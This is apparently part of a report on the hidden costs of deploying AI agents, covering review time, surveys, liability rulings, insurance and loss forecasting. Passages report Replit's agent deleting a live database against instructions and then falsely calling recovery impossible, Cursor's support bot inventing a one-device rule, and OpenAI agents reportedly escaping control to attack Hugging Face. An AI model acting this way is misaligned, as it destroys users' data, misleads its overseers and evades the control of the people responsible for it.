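A Danish study gives more reason to doubt the 11 hours than the cost of checking. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations in late 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. AI chatbots saved users an average of about 3 per cent of their working time, or roughly an hour in a 37-hour week. The records showed no significant change in pay or hours worked.

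The savings in the Danish study are workers' own estimates. Payroll records can't confirm them, because someone who saves an hour and spends it on another task still works a 37-hour week. The records do show whether the company's wage bill fell, which is the saving companies predict when they base a business case on salaries. The study predates most workplace agents, so its 3 per cent figure is a poor forecast for a system bought in late 2026. It is more useful as a reason not to calculate financial savings by multiplying hours saved by hourly pay.

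Hours spent checking AI agents' work show an undercount only if the business case assumed fewer. Suppose one company forecast that each employee would save 10 hours a week and spend 6 on checking and other support for the AI, a net saving of 4. Another forecast 11 hours saved and 2 hours of support, a net saving of 9. If employees at both companies save 11 hours and spend 6.4, the net saving is 4.6 hours. The first company beats its forecast, while the second falls short by 4.4 hours per employee a week, worth about $8,100 a year at $40 an hour and 46 working weeks. Glean's survey could not distinguish the two companies, because their employees would give the same answers.

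More checking can also accompany better results. Hinds and colleagues found that people who said AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work were more likely to have caught and fixed an AI error in the past month than those who had gained less. They also spent more of their AI time on botsitting, 40 per cent against 33 per cent. In a separate survey by Boston Consulting Group (BCG, 2026), nearly half of respondents said they now spent more time managing and directing AI than doing the work itself. Yet 42 per cent of the frontline employees who used AI regularly said it saved them at least a full workday a week.

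The reported hours may be too few to check AI-assisted work as thoroughly as a company expects. In Glean's survey, 39 per cent of workers sometimes delivered AI-assisted work they had not fully checked, and 12 per cent had knowingly delivered output they believed was wrong. A business case that assumed complete review would overestimate the hours spent on checking and underestimate the errors. The report's headline figure, that 69 per cent of AI users deliver unchecked or poorly understood work, is less useful because it includes people who used a tool their employer had not approved, even if they checked everything it produced.

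### Returns on AI

In KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), 76 per cent of senior leaders agreed that "AI is currently delivering meaningful business value for my organization", up from 64 per cent a quarter earlier. The survey covered 2,145 leaders in 20 countries, at organisations with annual revenue above $50 million. KPMG is an accounting and consulting firm that sells AI services.

In its press release, KPMG (2026) emphasised a much lower figure: only 7 per cent reported an "established ROI". The survey asked leaders which of six phases best described their organisation's progress with AI, and established return on investment was the last. A company that already profited from its agents but was still introducing them elsewhere might have chosen an earlier phase, such as "driving adoption", which 22 per cent chose. The 7 per cent may therefore leave out some companies that profited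 from agents. The question about business value, by contrast, can overstate the benefit, because an executive can agree that AI is valuable without having subtracted the cost of the people who check it.

Other surveys give different answers for similar reasons. Business Chief's *Why KPMG US's CEO Thinks Leaders Should Measure AI Impact* cites research by the accounting firm PwC in which only 12 per cent of chief executives said AI had brought cost savings and revenue benefits over the past year. If PwC counted only those who reported both, a company that cut costs by automating its invoices but did not increase its sales would be left out. More favourably, FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* (2026) describes McKinsey's annual survey, in which companies reported productivity gains and most planned to invest more, although operating costs were limiting the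 use of AI at several of them. The survey itself, McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), found that 44 per cent of respondents said their organisation was expanding AI across the enterprise, up from 38 per cent a year earlier. Managers who had lost money on their first projects would be less likely to expand, although some may be spending more only because their rivals are.

The CFO Survey, run by Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta, provides a rough check on such optimism. Nearly 750 executives reported that AI had raised productivity by an average of 1.8 per cent in 2025, which was more than their answers about revenue and employment implied. For example, if AI raised a company's revenue by 1 per cent and the number of employees stayed the same, revenue per employee would rise by 1 per cent, even if the finance chief reported a larger productivity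 gain.

Time spent on oversight could explain part of that gap, if executives counted the faster work but not the checking. But the extra output may not have reached customers yet, or may have been better quality at the same price. Executives may also have guessed too high. The survey did not collect forecast and actual spending on oversight, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

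KPMG asked more directly about the cost of agents, including whether companies had questioned, delayed or scaled back deployment "because the expected costs began to outweigh the value generated". Forty-nine per cent had delayed or scaled back, and about another fifth had questioned the decision without changing it. These answers are consistent with early forecasts having been too favourable. But KPMG defines AI costs as the operating costs of the systems, and respondents may have been thinking of the token bill, the cost of reviewers or disappointing benefits. The survey also doesn't show how many projects would still have made money.

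Only 35 per cent of the leaders KPMG surveyed said it was very clear where people should override, review or correct AI output, and about a quarter said it was unclear or that there were gaps. A company that has not decided which cases need review cannot forecast the hours of review with much accuracy. In the American part of the study, KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), 43 per cent of 204 leaders of companies with revenue of at least $1 billion named skills in human oversight as one of the biggest challenges in deploying agents, while 35 per cent named understanding usage-based costs. A shortage of capable reviewers would raise the cost of oversight, but KPMG did not ask whether companies had budgeted for it.

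In June 2025 Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40 per cent of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. KPMG's 49 per cent does not confirm this prediction, since a company can restart a delayed project or make a profit on a smaller one. Even if the prediction turns out to be right, it won't show how many cancellations resulted from oversight costs. Some companies will sensibly cancel after learning from a cheap trial that the agent needs too much supervision.

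### Job cuts and regret

In KPMG's survey, 29 per cent of leaders reported difficulty understanding and controlling AI operating costs. TechRadar claimed in the headline of *CEOs are being left baffled at the high cost*, its article on the survey, that replacing workers was not producing huge savings. The KPMG figures in the article do not support that claim, because they don't measure what companies saved after cutting jobs. A company may struggle to predict its AI bill and still spend far less on AI than it used to spend on pay.

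Another KPMG survey suggests that few large American companies plan job cuts because of AI. In Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026), 9 per cent of chief executives expected to reduce their workforce in 2026 because of AI investments, 55 per cent expected to hire more people and 36 per cent expected no change. Chief executives have good reasons not to announce layoffs in a survey, so 9 per cent may be too low. If the answers are roughly right, most business cases for AI at these companies depend on growth or on avoiding future hiring, and undercounted oversight costs would not show up as rehiring.

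In a 2025 survey of more than 1,000 senior decision-makers by Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, 39 per cent said their organisation had made employees redundant because of AI. Of those, 55 per cent, or about a fifth of the whole sample, admitted to wrong decisions about the redundancies.

Orgvue's percentage combines different reasons for regretting a redundancy. The remaining staff might now spend their days correcting an agent, but the manager might also have dismissed the wrong person, paid too much in severance or damaged morale. The percentage also has no comparison with redundancies unrelated to AI, which managers regret too. Klarna's reported savings suggest that managers can regret redundancies even when the project didn't lose money.

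Glean's survey gives some indication of what happens to the people who remain:

| Layoffs in the past year | Share of AI time spent botsitting | Workers who deliver work they could not explain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 27% |
| Yes, but the employer did not cite AI | 38% | 40% |
| Yes, and the employer cited AI | 45% | 71% |

If layoffs caused these differences, a company that cut staff would need more supervision of its AI just as it lost people to do it, and its remaining employees would be less able to provide it. Layoffs probably don't explain all of the differences, because companies that cite AI in layoffs may already rely on it more heavily, and heavy users reported more botsitting. A survey that followed the same employees from before a layoff until a year afterwards would separate the effect of layoffs from that of heavier AI use.

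### Unexpected AI bills

AI itself should be easier to budget for than oversight, because the company gets an invoice for it, but many companies still get it wrong. In McKinsey's *Burning through the AI budget*, 93 per cent of respondents reported exceeding their AI budgets. That survey was small, with 75 respondents in five industries, according to MarketScale's *60% of agentic AI costs go to response refinement*. In a survey of 101 people by the software company Retool, only 43 per cent were over budget, while 34 per cent were roughly on track and 24 per cent were spending less than planned.

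The gap is too large to be due to chance, even with samples this small. The two companies probably reached different kinds of firms. In its article, McKinsey offers to help companies cut AI costs by 20 to 30 per cent, and its respondents may have been those with the largest bills.

Neither figure shows how large the overruns were, but a survey by the research firm IDC (2026) in the Middle East, Türkiye and Africa does. It found that 61 per cent of organisations exceeded their 2025 budget for AI in the cloud, but 83 per cent of the overruns were below 15 per cent, so only about one in ten of all organisations surveyed overspent by more than that. These surveys are among the few that compare a budget with actual spending, and IDC's result suggests that overruns can be common without being large.

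Surveys that ask about unexpected AI costs produce more alarming numbers because a small surprise counts as much as a large one. *Most businesses say they've been caught out by unexpected high AI bills* (Hale, 2026) reports that 82 per cent of British IT leaders surveyed by the software company Asana had faced unexpected or unplanned AI cost increases within a year. IT Brief UK reports that 72 per cent of respondents to a survey by Harness, another software firm, had received an unexpected bill or seen costs jump. About half said nobody in their organisation was clearly responsible for AI costs, which fits EY's point about scattered budgets.

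Mavvrik, which sells software for managing AI costs, surveyed 396 enterprises in April and May 2026, according to CIO Dive. Of these, 62 per cent reported that an unexpected AI cost had materially altered a business decision. CFO Dive reports that a quarter of that group delayed or cancelled an AI project, which would be about 16 per cent of the whole sample. CIO Dive gives the quarter as a share of all respondents, so the share could be as high as 25 per cent. Either way, most of the companies surveyed did not delay or cancel a project because of an unexpected cost.

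Going over budget does not necessarily mean that the business case set the cost per task too low. Suppose a company budgets $100,000 for an agent to handle a million requests, but the agent handles two million for $180,000. The company is 80 per cent over budget, but each request costs 9 cents instead of the expected 10. If the extra requests were useful, the project is doing better than forecast. CIO Dive mentions reports that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months. Nobody can tell whether the forecast was bad or the tool was more popular than expected without knowing what Uber got for the money.

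Some of the extra use is wasteful. Hinds and colleagues describe a leaderboard at Meta that ranked employees by the number of tokens they used. The leader averaged 281 billion a month, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, which may well have exceeded the employee's pay. An engineer at another technology company admitted to asking AI questions that the documentation already answered, to avoid appearing to use it too little. In KPMG's survey, nearly two-thirds of organisations said they would consider incentives to encourage more use of AI. A forecast based on what the work requires will be too low if the company rewards employees for using more AI.

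Companies that misjudge their token bills may well misjudge reviewers' hours too, though the errors could differ in size. Token spending depends on the habits of thousands of employees and on changing prices, while managers decide how many reviewers to hire. If they hire too few, understaffing may lead to missed errors instead of overtime.

Underestimating oversight costs would often matter more than underestimating token costs by the same percentage. In McKinsey's estimate for a bank agent, oversight cost about three times as much as tokens. Underestimating token costs by 15 per cent would leave out about 3 per cent of the variable cost, compared with about 11 per cent for the same error on oversight.

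Companies are working harder to control their AI bills. In a 2026 survey cited by TechInformed, 98 per cent of specialists in managing technology spending said they handled AI costs, up from 63 per cent a year earlier. KPMG found that 53 per cent of organisations had dashboards for AI costs, 40 per cent had budgets for usage or tokens, and 54 per cent reviewed costs before approving a project. These reviews could include the hours people spend checking an agent's work, which token dashboards do not record.

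## What liability and rare large losses cost

A company can measure reviewers' hours because they recur every week, but a lawsuit or a destroyed database may not happen in any year for which the company has figures. Courts and insurers have begun to put prices on such failures, but most of the prices so far are very small or unknown.

### Who pays when a chatbot is wrong

In the best-known ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's small-claims Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Jake Moffatt C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages. In November 2022, just after Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told him that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The airline did not allow this.

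Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

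A small-claims decision carries little legal weight, and National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* says such a tribunal is unlikely to set the rules on AI and corporate liability. But in May 2026 a German appeal court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, reached a similar result. A chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a cosmetic-treatment company, had described the two doctors who run the company as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither of them held.

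Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside firm had built it and trained it on accurate material, and that users know AI makes mistakes. The court rejected these arguments, according to the judgment on the website of Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that sued. After the complaint, the company had stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter. The judges took the easy repair as evidence that Aesthetify controlled the chatbot and could have prevented the error before launch. A business case that leaves out testing before launch therefore omits something this court expects a careful company to do.

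The direct cost was again small. Aesthetify must pay €260 towards the association's costs, plus interest and the expenses of the case, and risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each further culpable breach. MME (2026), a law firm, notes that the company had shut the chatbot down but refused to sign a cease-and-desist declaration. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reports that the judgment is not final because the court allowed an appeal.

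Another German court ruled against Google in June 2026 over AI-written search summaries that had linked two Munich publishers to scams, although none of the cited sources did so. Heaton (2026) reports in *You can't blame the AI* that Google argued users could check the sources themselves, and that the court rejected this defence.

Not every court has sided with the user. City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay* describes a Chinese case in which a chatbot gave a man wrong information and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the developer for 9,999 yuan and lost because the court, also one of first instance, held that an AI system cannot make a binding offer.

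DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar decision in the United States as of June. But when a home-warranty company refused to pay a customer the $3,000 its chatbot had promised towards a new air conditioner, a Utah consumer regulator told KSL that a company is ultimately responsible (*What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise*).

These rulings add less to the net cost of automation than they seem to, because an airline is also liable when an employee misquotes a fare. If a chatbot makes fewer mistakes than the employees it replaced, the airline's legal costs could fall.

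### Developers and deployers

The company that uses an AI system, its deployer, has often bought it from a separate developer. The European Union has recently made it easier for some victims to sue the developer. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law and counts software as a product. It imposes strict liability, so victims must show that a defect caused their loss but not that anyone was careless. A correction, the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, clarifies that the directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

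The directive will not help most companies that buy agents. It lets people, but not businesses, claim compensation for injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as Moffatt's or an invoice agent's overpayment to a supplier. A company that substantially modifies an AI system it deploys can also become liable as if it were the manufacturer.

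The EU's AI Act instead requires oversight in advance. Companies that use AI for purposes the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring or assessing people's credit, have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They also have to monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for these uses. With either start date, a five-year business case for a hiring agent has to include the supervisors' pay.

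A 2025 California law, AB 316, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to DLA Piper, they can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable and whether someone else shared the fault.

California's own case against OpenAI concerns a developer's conduct during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) summarises the complaint of 16 November. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, over roughly two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to monitor its experiments properly. It also alleges that the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. In Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking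 risks* (2026), the attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says the lawsuit singles out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI also says it has strengthened its safeguards.

The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, as well as restitution, any profits from the violations and a court order to change OpenAI's practices. The penalties depend on what the court counts as a violation. They would come to $400,000 if it counted 80 incidents and $5 billion if it counted a million misled users. Nobody can sensibly estimate the expected loss from this case yet, and a company that uses an OpenAI agent to process invoices is not a defendant in it.

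### How liability changes the amount of checking

Making the developer pay can lead the deployer to check less. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) analyses this with a model in which a professional asks an AI system whether to go ahead with a risky job.

Most of the following figures come from an illustration in the paper, read here as thousands of dollars. A job earns the professional $4,000. There is a 30 per cent chance that it is unsafe, in which case it causes $20,000 of harm to other people and costs the professional $4,000 in lost reputation. The AI's advice rests on sound information 80 per cent of the time and is otherwise no better than a coin toss. For $200, the professional can check any advice to go ahead, which exposes 80 per cent of the unsound advice. The expected profit, before paying for the AI, is:

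| Who compensates the victims | Without checking | With checking |
|---|---|---|
| The professional | $1,920 | $2,044 |
| The developer | $2,520 | $2,164 |

A professional who has to compensate people harmed by an AI agent's mistakes earns more by checking its work. If the developer has to compensate them instead, checking reduces the professional's profit, because it mostly prevents losses that the developer would have paid for. A business case written under developer liability could correctly leave out review, even though more people are harmed without it.

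De Chiara and colleagues also find that when professionals stand to lose much more from a damaged reputation, developer liability sometimes leads to too much checking or makes people too reluctant to use the AI at all.

If only the deployer pays for harm, the developer has no reason to spend money on accuracy, because buyers in the model cannot see how much it has spent. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that deployer liability is better only where it leads to useful checking. With the figures above, a liable professional stops checking once about 89 per cent of the advice is sound, and by that point the developer should be liable. This conclusion depends on accuracy being hard to observe. If buyers could measure it reliably, making the deployer liable would give both sides the right incentives.

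A compromise would excuse deployers from liability if they could prove they had checked. In the model, this leads to too much checking, because people check to escape liability even when the check is not worth the money. Companies under such a rule would need a larger oversight budget than their error rates alone would justify.

### What insurers will cover

Insurers have been making it less certain that a company's existing insurance covers an agent's mistakes. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, using wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover professional errors and directors' decisions. These exclusions are optional, so a company has to check its own policy to see whether one applies.

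A low limit on AI claims can have nearly the same effect as excluding them. In 2025 a broker at Lockton gave the example of a technology policy that covers up to $5 million in losses but only $25,000 for AI-related claims. Such a policy would cover Moffatt's ticket many times over, but only 0.5% of a $5 million loss caused by AI.

Some newer policies cover AI specifically. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began selling cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London for AI tools that perform worse than expected. If a chatbot answered 95 per cent of questions correctly when the policy started and later fell to 85 per cent, the policy might pay for losses due to the decline. The business case would still have to include the cost of the original 5 per cent of errors as a running cost.

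Insurance can also come with an oversight requirement. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, links its insurance to an audit of the agent against a standard. The standard's safeguards include sending high-risk recommendations to a person for review. A company that bought insurance to save on reviewers might still need them.

Insurers rarely publish premiums for this kind of cover, so a sponsor would need a quote. The premium should exceed the expected loss because it also has to cover the insurer's staff and profit. In the example of replacing twenty clerks, the expected loss from a $20 million disaster was $200,000 a year. If the insurer paid out 60 cents in claims per dollar of premiums, full cover would cost about $333,000 a year. That would lower the project's NPV from $1.47 million to about $960,000, so the company could still afford the insurance. Finding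 an insurer willing to cover the whole $20 million might be harder.

### What past failures cost

The classic example of a large automation loss is much older than AI agents. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital started using new software to send orders to stock exchanges. A technician had not installed it on one of eight servers, and old code began to run there. While processing 212 customer orders, the system sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes. Knight lost about $460 million and needed an emergency investment of $400 million within days. A rival took it over the following year.

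Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, Knight had not designed these emails as alerts. The regulator fined the firm $12 million, less than 3 per cent of what the mistake had already cost it.

People can cause losses of this size without automation. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion closing positions that a single trader had secretly built up. A business case that counts the agent's worst failure should also count the worst an employee could do. The main difference is speed. The trader built up his positions over months, which gave the bank many chances to notice, while Knight lost an average of $10 million a minute.

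Most public incidents with AI agents have cost less, or have no published cost. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives during a trial by the investor Jason Lemkin, despite instructions not to change anything. Lemkin restored the data, although the agent had reported that recovery was impossible. Without a usable backup, the error could have cost far more, so the cost of an agent's mistake depends partly on precautions that appear in another department's budget.

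A few months earlier, a support bot at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* treats the episode as the next test after Moffatt's case. Some users announced they were cancelling. Those losses would show up in Cursor's sales figures, where they would be hard to separate from other cancellations.

Xinhua reports the damage from the attack on Hugging Face but doesn't give its cost. The agents gained access to five customer datasets, and OpenAI said its own customers' data and services were unaffected. Both companies had to investigate, and OpenAI also has to defend the lawsuit. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) adds that the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling investigators, so legal costs may have begun well before the suit.

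Like the public cases of failed staff cuts, these incidents show how large a loss can be but not how likely one is in a given year. Without that probability, nobody can calculate an expected loss.

### Forecasting a loss that probably won't happen

Many forecasts use the most likely value for each cost. This works reasonably well for the price of a software licence, but it leaves out the cost of a disaster with a 1 per cent chance, because the most likely value is zero.

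Suppose a company runs 40 agents, each with a 1 in 200 chance a year of causing a $10 million loss. The expected loss is $50,000 a year per agent, or $2 million for the company. If the risks are independent, the company has an 18 per cent chance of at least one such loss in a year and a 63 per cent chance over five years. If each agent's business case counts only the most likely outcome, which is no loss, all 40 will leave this cost out.

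The finance department can correct this more easily than the sponsors can. It could charge each project $50,000 a year and pool the money in a reserve, as an insurer would. Over five years the reserve would collect $10 million, enough to cover one loss but not two. Charging less for agents that could not delete records or make large payments might also encourage sponsors to reduce the risk.

The weak point is the estimate that each agent has a 1 in 200 chance of causing a disaster in a given year. A company with 40 agents and no disasters in its first year has learned little about whether that estimate is right. It had an 82 per cent chance of that result if the estimate was right, and would still have had about a 45 per cent chance if the true risk were four times as high.

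### One error repeated thousands of times

The 40 agents may not be independent either. If they all run on the same model, one flaw could affect all of them on the same day. One flaw could also affect thousands of the cases a single agent handles.

Twenty clerks who together process 10,000 refunds and get 2 per cent wrong will make about 200 mistakes. If the mistakes are unrelated, the total will nearly always be between 170 and 230. An agent could average the same number of mistakes if it had a 2 per cent chance of misunderstanding the refund rule and getting all 10,000 wrong, and otherwise made none. At $80 a mistake, the expected cost is $16,000 in both cases. The clerks' mistakes will cost about that much every time, while the agent's will usually cost nothing but occasionally cost $800,000.

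Real agents probably fall somewhere between these extremes. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the number of errors varies around its average, is

√(n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ])

where n is the number of cases, p is the error rate and ρ is the correlation between any two cases, from 0 if errors are unrelated to 1 if they always occur together. For the clerks, with no correlation, the formula gives 14 errors. With a correlation of just 0.01, it gives 141. A pilot with a few hundred cases might never encounter the situation that sets off the shared error, so it could produce an accurate-looking error rate and still say little about the worst month.

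Correlation between errors does not by itself raise their expected cost, and sometimes lowers it. Random checks find a repeated error quickly, and one repair can stop it everywhere, as Aesthetify's filter did, while retraining twenty clerks takes longer. But a repeated error can also lead to regulatory action or a group lawsuit when 200 unrelated mistakes would not. Robodebt is an example, because it applied the same unlawful averaging method to hundreds of thousands of people.

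Insurers also have reason to worry about correlated losses. An insurer with 1,000 unrelated customers can predict its yearly claims fairly well. If all 1,000 use the same AI model, the insurer may pay nothing for several years and then face claims from most of them at once. That could explain why insurers exclude a risk that is small for each customer.

### A discount rate that hides a claim

Managers often raise the discount rate for a risky project, which seems cautious. But a higher rate makes future costs look smaller as well as future savings, so it can favour a project whose worst costs arrive late.

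An agent that costs $40,000 to set up might save a company $100,000 a year for three years. If it also has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a lawsuit that the company settles for $4 million in the sixth year, the expected cost of the lawsuit is $400,000.

| Discount rate | Savings, in today's money | Expected settlement, in today's money | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | $253,000 | $239,000 | −$25,000 |
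| 15% | $228,000 | $173,000 | +$15,000 |
| 20% | $211,000 | $134,000 | +$37,000 |

At a discount rate of 9 per cent, the company should reject the project. A manager who raised the rate to 15 per cent out of worry about the lawsuit would approve it, and an even higher rate would make the project look better still.

The remedy is to adjust the settlement and leave the discount rate alone. A cautious company could replace the settlement figure with the fixed amount it would pay in the sixth year to be rid of the risk. If that amount were $450,000, the NPV at 9 per cent would fall to about −$55,000.

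This problem arises with legal claims, which can take years to resolve. Moffatt waited 15 months for a decision about C$650, and the last Robodebt settlement came about a decade after the scheme began. Ordinary oversight costs don't cause the problem, because reviewers are paid in the same years that the savings arrive, so the higher rate shrinks both. A firm that calculated NPV with its hurdle rate instead of its cost of capital would make the same error as the manager in the example. The error has no effect if the business case left the lawsuit out altogether, but that omission is a bigger fault in the forecast.

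### Moving the loss elsewhere

A finance director could reply that a company need not forecast these losses in detail because it has ways to avoid bearing them. One way is to limit what an agent can do. EY recommends "circuit breakers", such as spending ceilings and automatic shutoffs, before a company expands its use of agents. If Knight's losses built up evenly, a shutoff at $20 million would have stopped the trading after about two minutes and avoided more than 95 per cent of the loss. Such limits are probably the best of the available answers, because they prevent much of the loss itself. They work less well when an agent gives thousands of customers bad advice, because nothing in the company's accounts would trigger the shutoff.

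A company can also try to make its vendor pay, and some vendors accept certain risks. De Chiara and colleagues mention Microsoft's promise to defend paying customers against copyright claims over its AI's output, and suggest that it encourages customers to adopt the product and commits Microsoft to preventing infringements. But software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at around a year's fees. The company in the clerks example spends $120,000 a year on running its agent. Even if all of that went to the vendor, the company could recover at most 0.6 per cent of a $20 million loss under such a cap. The contract also does not bind customers, who can still sue the deployer, as Aesthetify found when it pointed to the firm that had built its chatbot.

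Many of the losses fall on other people, so a company can leave them out of its business case without undercounting its own costs. If Air Canada's chatbot had cost 10,000 passengers C$650 each, as it did Moffatt, they would have lost C$6.5 million. Few people would spend 15 months pursuing C$650. If one in a hundred did, the airline would pay about C$65,000 in damages. A business case that forecast C$65,000 would be accurate for the airline, although passengers would bear the other 99 per cent of the loss.

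That forecast would still be risky over several years because it assumes that people with small losses will keep bearing them. But a consumer association brought the case against Aesthetify, and California's attorney general is suing OpenAI on the public's behalf. In the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the state argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. If such cases succeed, companies will have to pay for losses that their business cases correctly left out at the time of approval.
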